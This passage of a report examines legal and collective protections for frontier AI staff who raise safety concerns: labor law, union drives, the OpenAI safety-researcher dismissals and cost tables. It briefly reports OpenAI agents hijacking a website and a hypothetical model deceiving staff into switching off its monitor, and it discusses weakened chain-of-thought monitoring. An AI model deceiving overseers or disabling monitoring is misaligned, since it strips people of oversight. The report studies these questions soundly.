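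It would therefore make sense for the engineer with the bioweapon results to raise the danger separately from the treatment of staff. The engineer could report the danger to California's Attorney General under SB 53, and colleagues could jointly protest any retaliation. If the company then fired those colleagues, they could file a charge with the Board.

### Severance agreements and *McLaren Macomb*

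Section 7 can also apply to the agreements companies offer departing employees. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*, McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, furloughed eleven employees without bargaining with their union, then dealt with them directly over severance. The severance agreement forbade them to disclose its terms to almost anyone or to make statements that could harm the hospital's image.

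In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that McLaren Macomb, a hospital, broke the law merely by offering employees severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, because the clauses discouraged employees from using their Section 7 rights. The offer was illegal even if the hospital never enforced the clauses or threatened anybody. Narrower clauses may still be lawful, such as confidentiality clauses limited to trade secrets or non-disparagement clauses limited to defamation, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*.

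OpenAI's old exit agreement, which barred former staff from criticizing the company or acknowledging the agreement, would very likely have failed this test. A departing researcher offered similar terms today could challenge them by filing a charge, without having to breach the agreement. Supervisors could not, even though they include some of the people who know most about a company's decisions.

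The ruling has narrowly survived so far. The federal appeals court decided the hospital's case without adopting the Board's broad standard, which remained binding on the agency, according to Fredrikson. In April 2026 the Board applied the standard again in *Prime Communications*. Venable reports that two members said they did so only because there was no three-member majority to overrule it.

The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August. On 26 August the agency's general counsel, Crystal Carey, published a list of precedents to challenge. Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports that Carey had already asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case involving Valley Radiology. A judge had ordered the company to rescind or revise its severance clauses, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

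The Board does not appear to have decided that case yet. If it overrules *McLaren Macomb*, employers may be able to offer broad clauses again as long as they don't otherwise coerce employees. Carey's list also includes precedents on remedies and on what counts as protected concerted activity, so protection for letters and petitions could narrow too. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority has already ended a set of tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. This change makes it easier to fire a researcher who loses their temper while arguing for a group of colleagues.

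### Google's walkout and the dismissals that followed

Google employees walked out in November 2018 after *The New York Times* reported that the company had found a sexual misconduct allegation against Andy Rubin, a senior executive, credible and had paid him $90 million when he left. Rubin denied the allegation. The organizers' demands included an end to forced private arbitration of harassment claims. Google agreed to this a week later, and in 2019 it ended forced arbitration for all disputes with its employees.

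The Google walkout was a very clear example of concerted activity, since it was a mass protest about harassment at work. Even so, two of its organizers accused the company of retaliation, which Google denied.

In November 2019, a year after the walkout, Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, including protests against its work for the US border agency. It said they had broken data-security rules, partly by looking through colleagues' documents and calendars. In December it fired a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser notice telling colleagues about their right to organize. The notice appeared when they visited the website of a consulting firm Google had hired, which was known for helping employers resist unions. These dismissals reached the labor board.

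The agency took a year to issue a complaint, which covered only two of the five dismissals. In 2021 its acting general counsel revived the claims of the other three workers, who had protested the border contracts. A hearing began that August. The workers settled privately with Google, and the case ended without a ruling more than two years after the dismissals.

A ruling could have helped settle whether Section 7 protects staff who object to a contract on ethical grounds. The question came up again in April 2024, when Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud deal with Israel. The fired workers also complained to the Board, which does not appear to have ruled on the dismissals.

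A company can delay the process further by challenging the agency itself. SpaceX fired eight employees over a 2022 open letter that criticized Elon Musk's public behavior and asked the company to enforce its harassment policy. The agency issued a complaint in January 2024, and SpaceX sued at once, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. In August 2025 a federal appeals court kept the labor case on hold, and the Board has never ruled on whether the letter was protected.

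For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide any cases. Carey's first priority is to reduce what Foley describes as a historic backlog. Section 7 may help a researcher recover lost pay years later, but it can't keep them in their job during the week before a dangerous release.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In London, staff at Google DeepMind are trying to form what would be the first recognized union at a frontier AI company. Many of them belong to United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). In May 2026, shortly after Google's Pentagon deal, 98% of the CWU members who voted supported seeking recognition jointly with another union, Unite. There had been no vote among DeepMind's staff as a whole (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), so the result is weak evidence of how most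 of them felt.

The unions gave management ten working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks. On 19 May DeepMind declined to recognize them but offered to continue discussions through Acas, a public mediation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

If an employer refuses recognition, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot and require the employer to bargain. The committee must first settle which employees the union would represent, which the two sides may dispute. UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, who are organizing through the same CWU branch, needed a formal hearing in October after the two sides could not agree whether to include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). At DeepMind, the same question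 could determine whether senior researchers are in the union.

Winning a ballot has recently become easier. The statutory procedure used to require yes votes from at least 40% of the staff concerned, as well as a majority of those voting. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of staff at 1,200, so the unions would have needed at least 480 yes votes. Now a majority of those voting is enough, so if 600 people vote, 301 can win recognition for everyone.

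As of 1 December 2026, the vote had not taken place. Organizers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the staff would take part. In November, a third union, Prospect, gained permission to recruit in Google's UK offices under a new law on workplace access, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). This may bring in more members or divide them.

Even a successful application for union recognition can take a long time, and some fail. CWU applied for recognition at a single Apple store in Cambridge in May 2025. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

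### A right to refuse work

DeepMind's organizers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, to restore its old promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and to create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to be able to refuse a project on moral grounds.

Management argues that the union could negotiate over pay, hours and holiday, but not over which contracts the company accepts or which technologies staff work on. Management is largely right about what the law can force it to do. When the committee imposes recognition on a British employer, the employer must bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add more. US law goes somewhat further and also requires bargaining over "other terms and conditions of employment", which include discipline.

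Google could still agree to discuss anything, and a union could press it to do so. Of the four demands, the right to refuse work is the easiest to defend as an employment matter, because it concerns an employee's duties and whether the company can punish them for refusing. British law protects strikes only if they are mainly about matters such as working conditions, duties or dismissals. A strike over the right to refuse would be more likely to qualify than one to end a military contract.

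This right would have helped Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned over Google's military work. It would do less for an engineer who wants to stop a release, because a colleague could prepare the model if the engineer refused. Refusal stops a project only if nearly everyone with the necessary skills refuses, or if replacing those who refuse takes too long.

Some staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Managers could find this hard to detect, since research often fails anyway. It would be legally risky in the United States, because Section 7 generally does not protect employees who stay at work and collect their pay while refusing part of the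 job.

The campaign may already have had some effect on Google's contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is considering amending lifetime non-disparagement clauses for existing staff as well as new hires. Liguori's public criticism is probably the main reason, but employees also think the bad publicity has made managers more cautious towards the organizers.

### Organizing at other companies

The Alphabet Workers Union has been open to Google's US staff and contractors since 2021. People can join it without a workplace vote, but US employers generally don't have to bargain with a union that lacks majority support. The union's members still have Section 7 rights.

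In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures to Google's chief executive, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More than seven times as many people signed it as signed the petition against the Pentagon deal. Layoffs threaten people across the company, and a petition about them has much clearer legal protection than one about the deal.

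Steinhorn also describes growing interest in organizing at Meta and Microsoft, where staff worry about layoffs and workplace surveillance. According to a DeepMind employee, some Anthropic employees support organizing because they fear that the company's governance could centralize power. This account is secondhand, and it describes support for the idea rather than a request for union recognition.

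### What a union has that a letter lacks

An open letter gives its signers no further help once the company has received it, but a union can keep paying for lawyers and representatives and take up a member's case, as SPEEA did for two Boeing engineers.

A union can also negotiate a dismissal procedure. Most US employers can fire people without giving a reason, but union contracts usually require "just cause" and let the union challenge a dismissal before an arbitrator. About 600 technology workers at *The New York Times* won this protection in December 2024, after a week-long strike. They had voted to unionize in March 2022, more than two and a half years earlier. In Britain, employees can bring a union representative to a disciplinary hearing even if the employer doesn't recognize the union.

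**Strike pay** is money that a union gives members during a strike, usually meant to cover basic bills. The United Auto Workers paid $500 a week in 2023, which would replace less than 7% of a $400,000 salary. Strike pay goes to people taking part in an approved strike, so an engineer fired for leaking a document would normally get nothing.

A union of AI staff could set up a separate fund for such cases. If 1,200 members each paid an extra $100 a month, they would raise $1.44 million a year, enough to pay 24 people $10,000 a month for six months. A union also largely avoids the adverse selection that threatens a whistleblower pool, because most members join over pay or job security and have no plans to disclose anything.

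Finally, a union can speak for its members without naming them. John Chadfield, a CWU official, has criticized Google's military contracts in the press, and Google can't fire him. DeepMind employees who support the drive have mostly spoken anonymously. According to Steinhorn, they took some inspiration from Serbia's student movement, which avoided having leaders the authorities could single out.

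Acting through a union works for opinions and demands but is much less safe for secrets. An engineer who gives test results to a union official may breach an NDA, as with any other outsider. The engineer should speak to the union's lawyer instead.

### Why so few researchers have joined

In the US, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all workers, according to the official figures Steinhorn cites. High pay is one reason. Another is that many own shares in their employer, so a strike that hurts the company also costs them money.

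Protecting their shares could also give employees a reason to unionize. A US employer has to bargain with a recognized union over pay, including equity. A contract that stopped the company from canceling vested shares could cut the engineer's expected cost of $720,000 by up to $360,000, and a just-cause clause would reduce it further. Few letters could achieve that, because their signers are asking for a promise rather than negotiating an enforceable contract.

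AI researchers have more bargaining power than most employees, at least for now. Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind worries about losing people and hasn't had layoffs in years. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that their influence had declined since 2018 because of cost-cutting, AI spending and layoffs across the industry. Some DeepMind staff want to unionize before the company can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too. This is a good argument for moving quickly, because models already do a lot of AI research.

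Disagreement over aims may be the hardest problem. The union drive at DeepMind grew largely out of opposition to Israel's use of Google's technology, though one member joined out of concern about authoritarian governments more generally. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's risk to human survival than about military contracts. Others mainly want to keep their jobs. A recognized union would have to represent all of them, including staff who are happy to work for the Pentagon.

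A right to refuse work causes less conflict among union members than a ban on military contracts, because members don't have to agree on which projects are wrong. A union that campaigns mainly on one cause may struggle to win a majority, but one that focuses on pay and layoffs may have little interest in a dispute over a safety test. Protection against being fired for raising a concern is probably the best common ground, since it is useful to almost everyone and clearly about employment.

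## How the mechanisms fit frontier AI staff

Few AI researchers have a union contract that requires good cause for dismissal, so a US employer can usually fire them without a detailed explanation. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, even though they had colleagues who shared their concerns, contacts at outside safety groups and plenty of press attention.

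### The dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

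The dispute goes back to 1 September, when *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Safety staff can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful by reading its **chain of thought**, the text it produces while working through a problem. Astra's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. That month the company's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. (California generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but it makes an exception for investigations of misconduct.)

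Constantin recounts that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected the three of telling him about the internal design of its models, which they deny. Redwood had examined OpenAI's records alongside METR, so some staff had legitimate reasons to talk to people there.

On 8 October the researchers published a joint letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI replied publicly the next day. The two sides disagree on almost everything that matters:

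| Disputed point | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information | A pretext for punishing safety work |
| Contact with METR | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | OpenAI told Korbak this was the reason, and talking to METR was his job |
| *The Information*'s article | Reportedly a suspected leak | None of them was the source |
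| An executive's email | No public details | Wang had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| The company's rules | Clear | Still developing during the investigation |

OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident in its comments for Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). But it said in a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it involved that work.

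Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has never said what information the three mishandled. It may have good reasons not to discuss that in public, but it could have told the researchers in writing, and Korbak says it gave him only a verbal explanation. The researchers' letter also leaves gaps. It does not mention the Signal chats. According to the letter, Balesni shared materials after removing sensitive details, but OpenAI may have disagreed with him about which details were sensitive.

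A similar disagreement arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations in the 2026 letter, including placing outside auditors inside the company and setting clear rules for how staff may work with them. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Twenty House Democrats then asked the company for an explanation, which it does not appear to have published. None of the three is publicly known to have sued.

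### Why the law probably didn't protect them

California law protects certain reports to the government or inside the company, but not reports to a private safety group. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that would protect such a disclosure and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted fairly, because nobody outside knew what the researchers had shared.

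If OpenAI had authorized everything the three told METR and Redwood, they were doing their jobs and didn't need whistleblower law to excuse a breach of contract. But authorization would not have protected them from being fired, because most US employers can fire someone who followed the rules, as long as the real reason isn't illegal.

The three might have a better claim if they had earlier reported a suspected legal violation to a manager. Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. A documented breach of an information policy could provide that evidence. Careless contact with an outsider can therefore weaken an employee's protection for a proper internal report.

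The same problem makes coordinated disclosure risky. People can't act together without communicating, and an employer can object to how they communicated without mentioning their concern. The employer's investigation can also spread, because a suspect's chats may lead to colleagues who have done nothing wrong. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had worked together on a paper about chain-of-thought monitoring before they joined OpenAI, so frequent contact between them was hardly suspicious in itself.

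Labor law doesn't give colleagues a right to share model designs with each other, so a group should take any confidential facts to a lawyer. Its members should also keep their existing messages once they expect an investigation or a lawsuit. Deleting them could be unlawful, and it would make the group look guilty even if it had done nothing wrong.

The effect on other staff may matter more than the three dismissals. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Suppose the engineer in the invented example believes this and raises their estimate of the chance of dismissal once identified from 50% to 80%. This increase applies only to the $400,000 of lost income, and the engineer has a 60% chance of being identified, so the expected cost of speaking out rises by $72,000, even if the belief is wrong. OpenAI could lower this cost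 by publishing precise rules.

### What the companies have to protect

AI companies have strong reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. Stealing a trained model means copying a huge file, which a security team has some chance of noticing, but an employee can explain an important design idea in one message and save a rival months of failed experiments. Controls on large downloads don't prevent this, so companies have to rely on rules about what staff can say.

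The threat is also real. Free Press Journal mentions that weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives held sensitive discussions. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were spying. But a security team that has just dealt with such a case will be more suspicious of disappearing messages than a researcher who uses them with all their friends.

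Trade-secret law adds to the pressure for secrecy because it protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that lets staff share designs informally with people they trust may find it harder to sue someone who steals those designs. Some details are also dangerous no matter who has them. For example, a full account of how a model got past its monitor could help someone build a model that does it better.

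These are good reasons to control details, but much weaker reasons to hide that a failure happened. "Our monitoring was off for nine days" reveals nothing about a model's design. The companies' case is also weaker when the outsider is an auditor they invited. If OpenAI wants METR to understand an incident, someone has to answer METR's questions, and that person needs to know in advance which answers could get them fired. A written list of approved subjects and recipients would protect the company's secrets and its staff.

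### What only insiders can see

According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. On the day of that letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Catching an incident that engineers already know about is easier than catching a new one, but the replay still suggests the two employees were asking for something useful.

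Outsiders discovered several of OpenAI's other failures. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. According to Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), those researchers thought OpenAI had known of the hijacking by June. In September, the office asked the company when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate. The break-in and the hijacking both left traces on other people's computers. A monitor that nobody has switched on and a manager's decision to skip a test leave no such traces. Insiders are therefore most important before anything has gone wrong, but the law protects them least at that stage.

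Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap, but they depend on the company for access. Casar complained in a follow-up letter to OpenAI that METR still listed as an open question whether the Hugging Face incident belonged to a broader pattern. In late September the White House and several AI companies signed an accord that commits each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so an auditor who gets too little access cannot enforce it. Koch and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that under such a system each company shares what it wants and hides the rest. All three have an interest in the question, because they help AI whistleblowers or have worked inside a frontier lab, but the delayed disclosures support their argument.

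Astra makes the problem worse. Blumenthal's office also asked OpenAI whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. A recurrent model can run its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing any text, so more of its reasoning is unreadable. If auditors can learn less from the chain of thought, they have to rely more on staff who know how the model was trained and which tests it failed.

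### Internal channels and published policies

Most employees first take a concern to someone inside the company, so a good internal channel could prevent many of the disputes in which they later need a lawyer. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to run an anonymous channel, update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The monthly update is valuable because hearing nothing often persuades people to take a concern outside the company.

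A quarterly report to directors is too slow when a model is due for release in a week. Anonymity helps less in a small team. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reached executives, but the executives disagreed with them. A reporting channel needs someone who can delay a release, or at least make executives record their reasons for going ahead.

In July 2025, AIWI and a coalition of whistleblowing groups and academics began asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. The campaign's first level covers the policy itself, including who may use it and what protection it promises. The second level covers evidence that the policy works, such as the number of reports and their outcomes.

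At the launch, only one of the six companies the campaign was targeting had published its policy. That was OpenAI, which did so after the outcry over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not. None of the major companies had published figures on outcomes. Some may have published more since then, particularly after SB 53 took effect. (Anthropic's perfect score in the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index was for a declaration about its contracts, which is a different matter.)

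Publishing a policy for reporting concerns does a company little harm, because the policy contains procedures and promises rather than trade secrets. Job applicants can then compare employers, and lawyers can advise employees without asking the company for a copy. Employees also don't have to ask how to report a concern, which would reveal that they may have one.

But OpenAI's experience shows the limits of the first level. OpenAI is the only company with a published policy, and it is now accused of firing people on a pretext. The policy covers how to raise a concern, while the dispute is about handling information and talking to evaluators. Outcome figures would be more informative. If a company reported that 40 people had used its channel and that three had left within a year, staff could compare that with ordinary turnover. Companies with few reports would have to combine several years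 of data to avoid identifying anyone.

### One monitoring failure, two versions

Suppose three engineers work for a large AI developer in California. The first maintains the software that monitors AI agents, the second runs safety tests, and the third looks after servers and has no safety duties. They discover that the monitor recorded nothing for nine days while an unreleased model was doing work inside the company.

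In version A, the model had deceived staff into switching the monitor off, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The company reports this to the state, as it must, but leaves out the nine days. Anyone reading the report would think staff had caught the model at once.

In version B, a faulty software update had switched the monitor off. Nobody knows of any harm, and the company had no duty to report to the state and had never promised continuous monitoring. The engineers want to check what the model did during those nine days, but their managers want to release it on schedule.

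**Counsel.** The engineers should see a lawyer first. In version A, the lawyer would probably tell them that they have reasonable grounds to suspect a misleading statement to the state, and that California's general whistleblower law covers all three. In version B, the general law doesn't help because nobody has broken a rule. SB 53 would not cover the server engineer. It might cover the other two, but only if they reasonably believe that the unchecked model poses a specific and substantial catastrophic risk, and a gap in the records is probably not enough to support that belief.

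Legal advice removes the risk of a serious mistake, such as sending a protected report to the wrong person. It doesn't reduce any other burden of reporting, and it adds a small legal fee. The engineer who maintains the monitor needs separate advice, because the company may blame that engineer for the failure and the other two may become witnesses.

**Internal report.** Next, the engineers write to someone with the authority to correct the problem. This doesn't breach an NDA, so it carries almost no risk of a lawsuit. In version A, the law forbids retaliation for it, and the company may correct its report to the state within days. In version B, the company may well agree to check the model, since that takes less effort than arguing. If it refuses, it can also lawfully fire all three. In both versions, signing the report removes any doubt about who raised the concern, though the first two engineers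 could use the anonymous channel if their concern meets SB 53's standard.

**Regulator.** In version A, if the company doesn't correct its report, the engineers can go to California's Attorney General. They can describe the missing records and where the company keeps them, so that the state can demand them. The trade-secret immunity should apply if they report in confidence and solely to expose the suspected violation. Reporting this way removes most of the legal risk of going outside the company. The engineers could still be unlawfully dismissed, for which a court might compensate them years later, and other employers might not want to hire them.

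In version B, the engineers have no violation to report. If they send the monitoring records to the Attorney General anyway, they may breach their NDAs without any immunity. Their lawyer should first find out whether the office would accept a general description instead.

OpenAI is a partial exception. When it restructured in 2025, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts. One requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. An OpenAI engineer who knew that directors had refused to have a model checked because they wanted to protect revenue could therefore report a possible breach of the company's agreement with the attorneys general. But managers usually make such decisions, and it is unclear how far the obligation applies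 below the board. The engineer's lawyer would also have to work out whether such a breach violates the law.

**Joint statement.** In version A, the engineers would give up much of the protection they gained by going to the state if they published the missing facts. They should leave those facts with the Attorney General. If the company punishes one of them, the others and their colleagues can publicly protest the punishment. Labor law is much more likely to protect that protest than publication of the facts.

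In version B, the engineers can't safely reveal the nine-day gap, but they can ask colleagues to sign a general statement that no company should release a model after a monitoring failure until it has checked what the model did. If only three people signed, managers would know at once which failure prompted the statement, but with 300 signers, possibly including some from rival companies, it could be about any team. The statement may make the signers feel less isolated and make firing them more embarrassing. But they have little legal protection, because the statement is about public safety and not their working conditions.

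**Fund.** In version A, the engineers report to an official body, which meets one of The Signals Network's main conditions for a grant. A grant could pay for a retaliation claim and some living costs. If they lose their jobs, a lawyer might also take the case for a share of the winnings. In version B, the engineers have complained only to their managers, so they can get free advice but probably no grant. A lawyer would be less willing to take their case on those terms, since an employee fired for an unprotected complaint may have no claim. The engineers' company shares remain unprotected in both versions.

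A union contract would make the biggest difference in version B. A just-cause clause would let the engineers challenge a dismissal before an arbitrator without proving that anyone had broken a law. In version A, it would give them a second and perhaps faster remedy. Since almost no US AI lab has such a contract, the engineers would more likely have to file a charge with the labor board. Filing is free, but the case can take years, and engineers who supervise others wouldn't be covered.

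In the invented example from earlier, an engineer who signs a report faces likely losses of $1.2 million. In version A, using protected channels removes roughly all of the $80,000 attributed to the risk of a lawsuit. An even chance of recovering lost pay reduces the losses by another $100,000, leaving $1.02 million. In version B, an engineer who reports only to managers also avoids the lawsuit but has no claim for lost pay, leaving $1.12 million.

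If a court restores none of their shares, the fact that a law was broken is therefore worth only $100,000 to each engineer. A contract that fully prevented unfair dismissal and loss of shares would save $700,000 in version A and $800,000 in version B. In both versions, $320,000 of career harm would remain, because a contract with one employer cannot make another employer hire someone.

### Which mechanism reduces which cost

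The table below rates each mechanism against the five harms employees risk by speaking out, using evidence from all the industries covered so far. "Shown" means a documented case or study supports the effect somewhere, even if only for a few people and outside AI. "Plausible" means the mechanism could reduce the harm, but the evidence is limited or indirect. "Absent" means the mechanism does not directly reduce the harm. An information escrow is rated plausible for all five because it could stop an employer from identifying anyone, but it loses much of that effect once depositors come forward.

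| Mechanism | Lost income | Legal bills | Lost shares | Blacklisting | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal defense fund | Plausible | Shown: free or paid lawyers | Absent | Absent | Plausible |
| Mutual aid or income support | Shown: unemployment benefits | Absent | Absent | Absent | Plausible |
| Joint letter of opinion | Plausible | Absent | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Joint report to officials | Plausible | Plausible | Absent | Absent | Plausible |
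| Information escrow | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Pressure from officials | Shown: McDonald at Thiokol | Shown: Wigand's lawsuit | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rewards, where there is a fine | Shown: SEC awards | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Absent |
| No-penalty reporting program | Shown: airline staff | Plausible | Plausible | Absent | Plausible |
| Union or protected group action | Shown: Washington Aluminum | Shown: free prosecution by the labor board | Plausible | Absent | Plausible |
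| Contract terms dropped under public pressure | Absent | Plausible | Shown: OpenAI in 2024 | Absent | Plausible |
| Internal channel with a published policy | Plausible | Plausible | Absent | Absent | Plausible |
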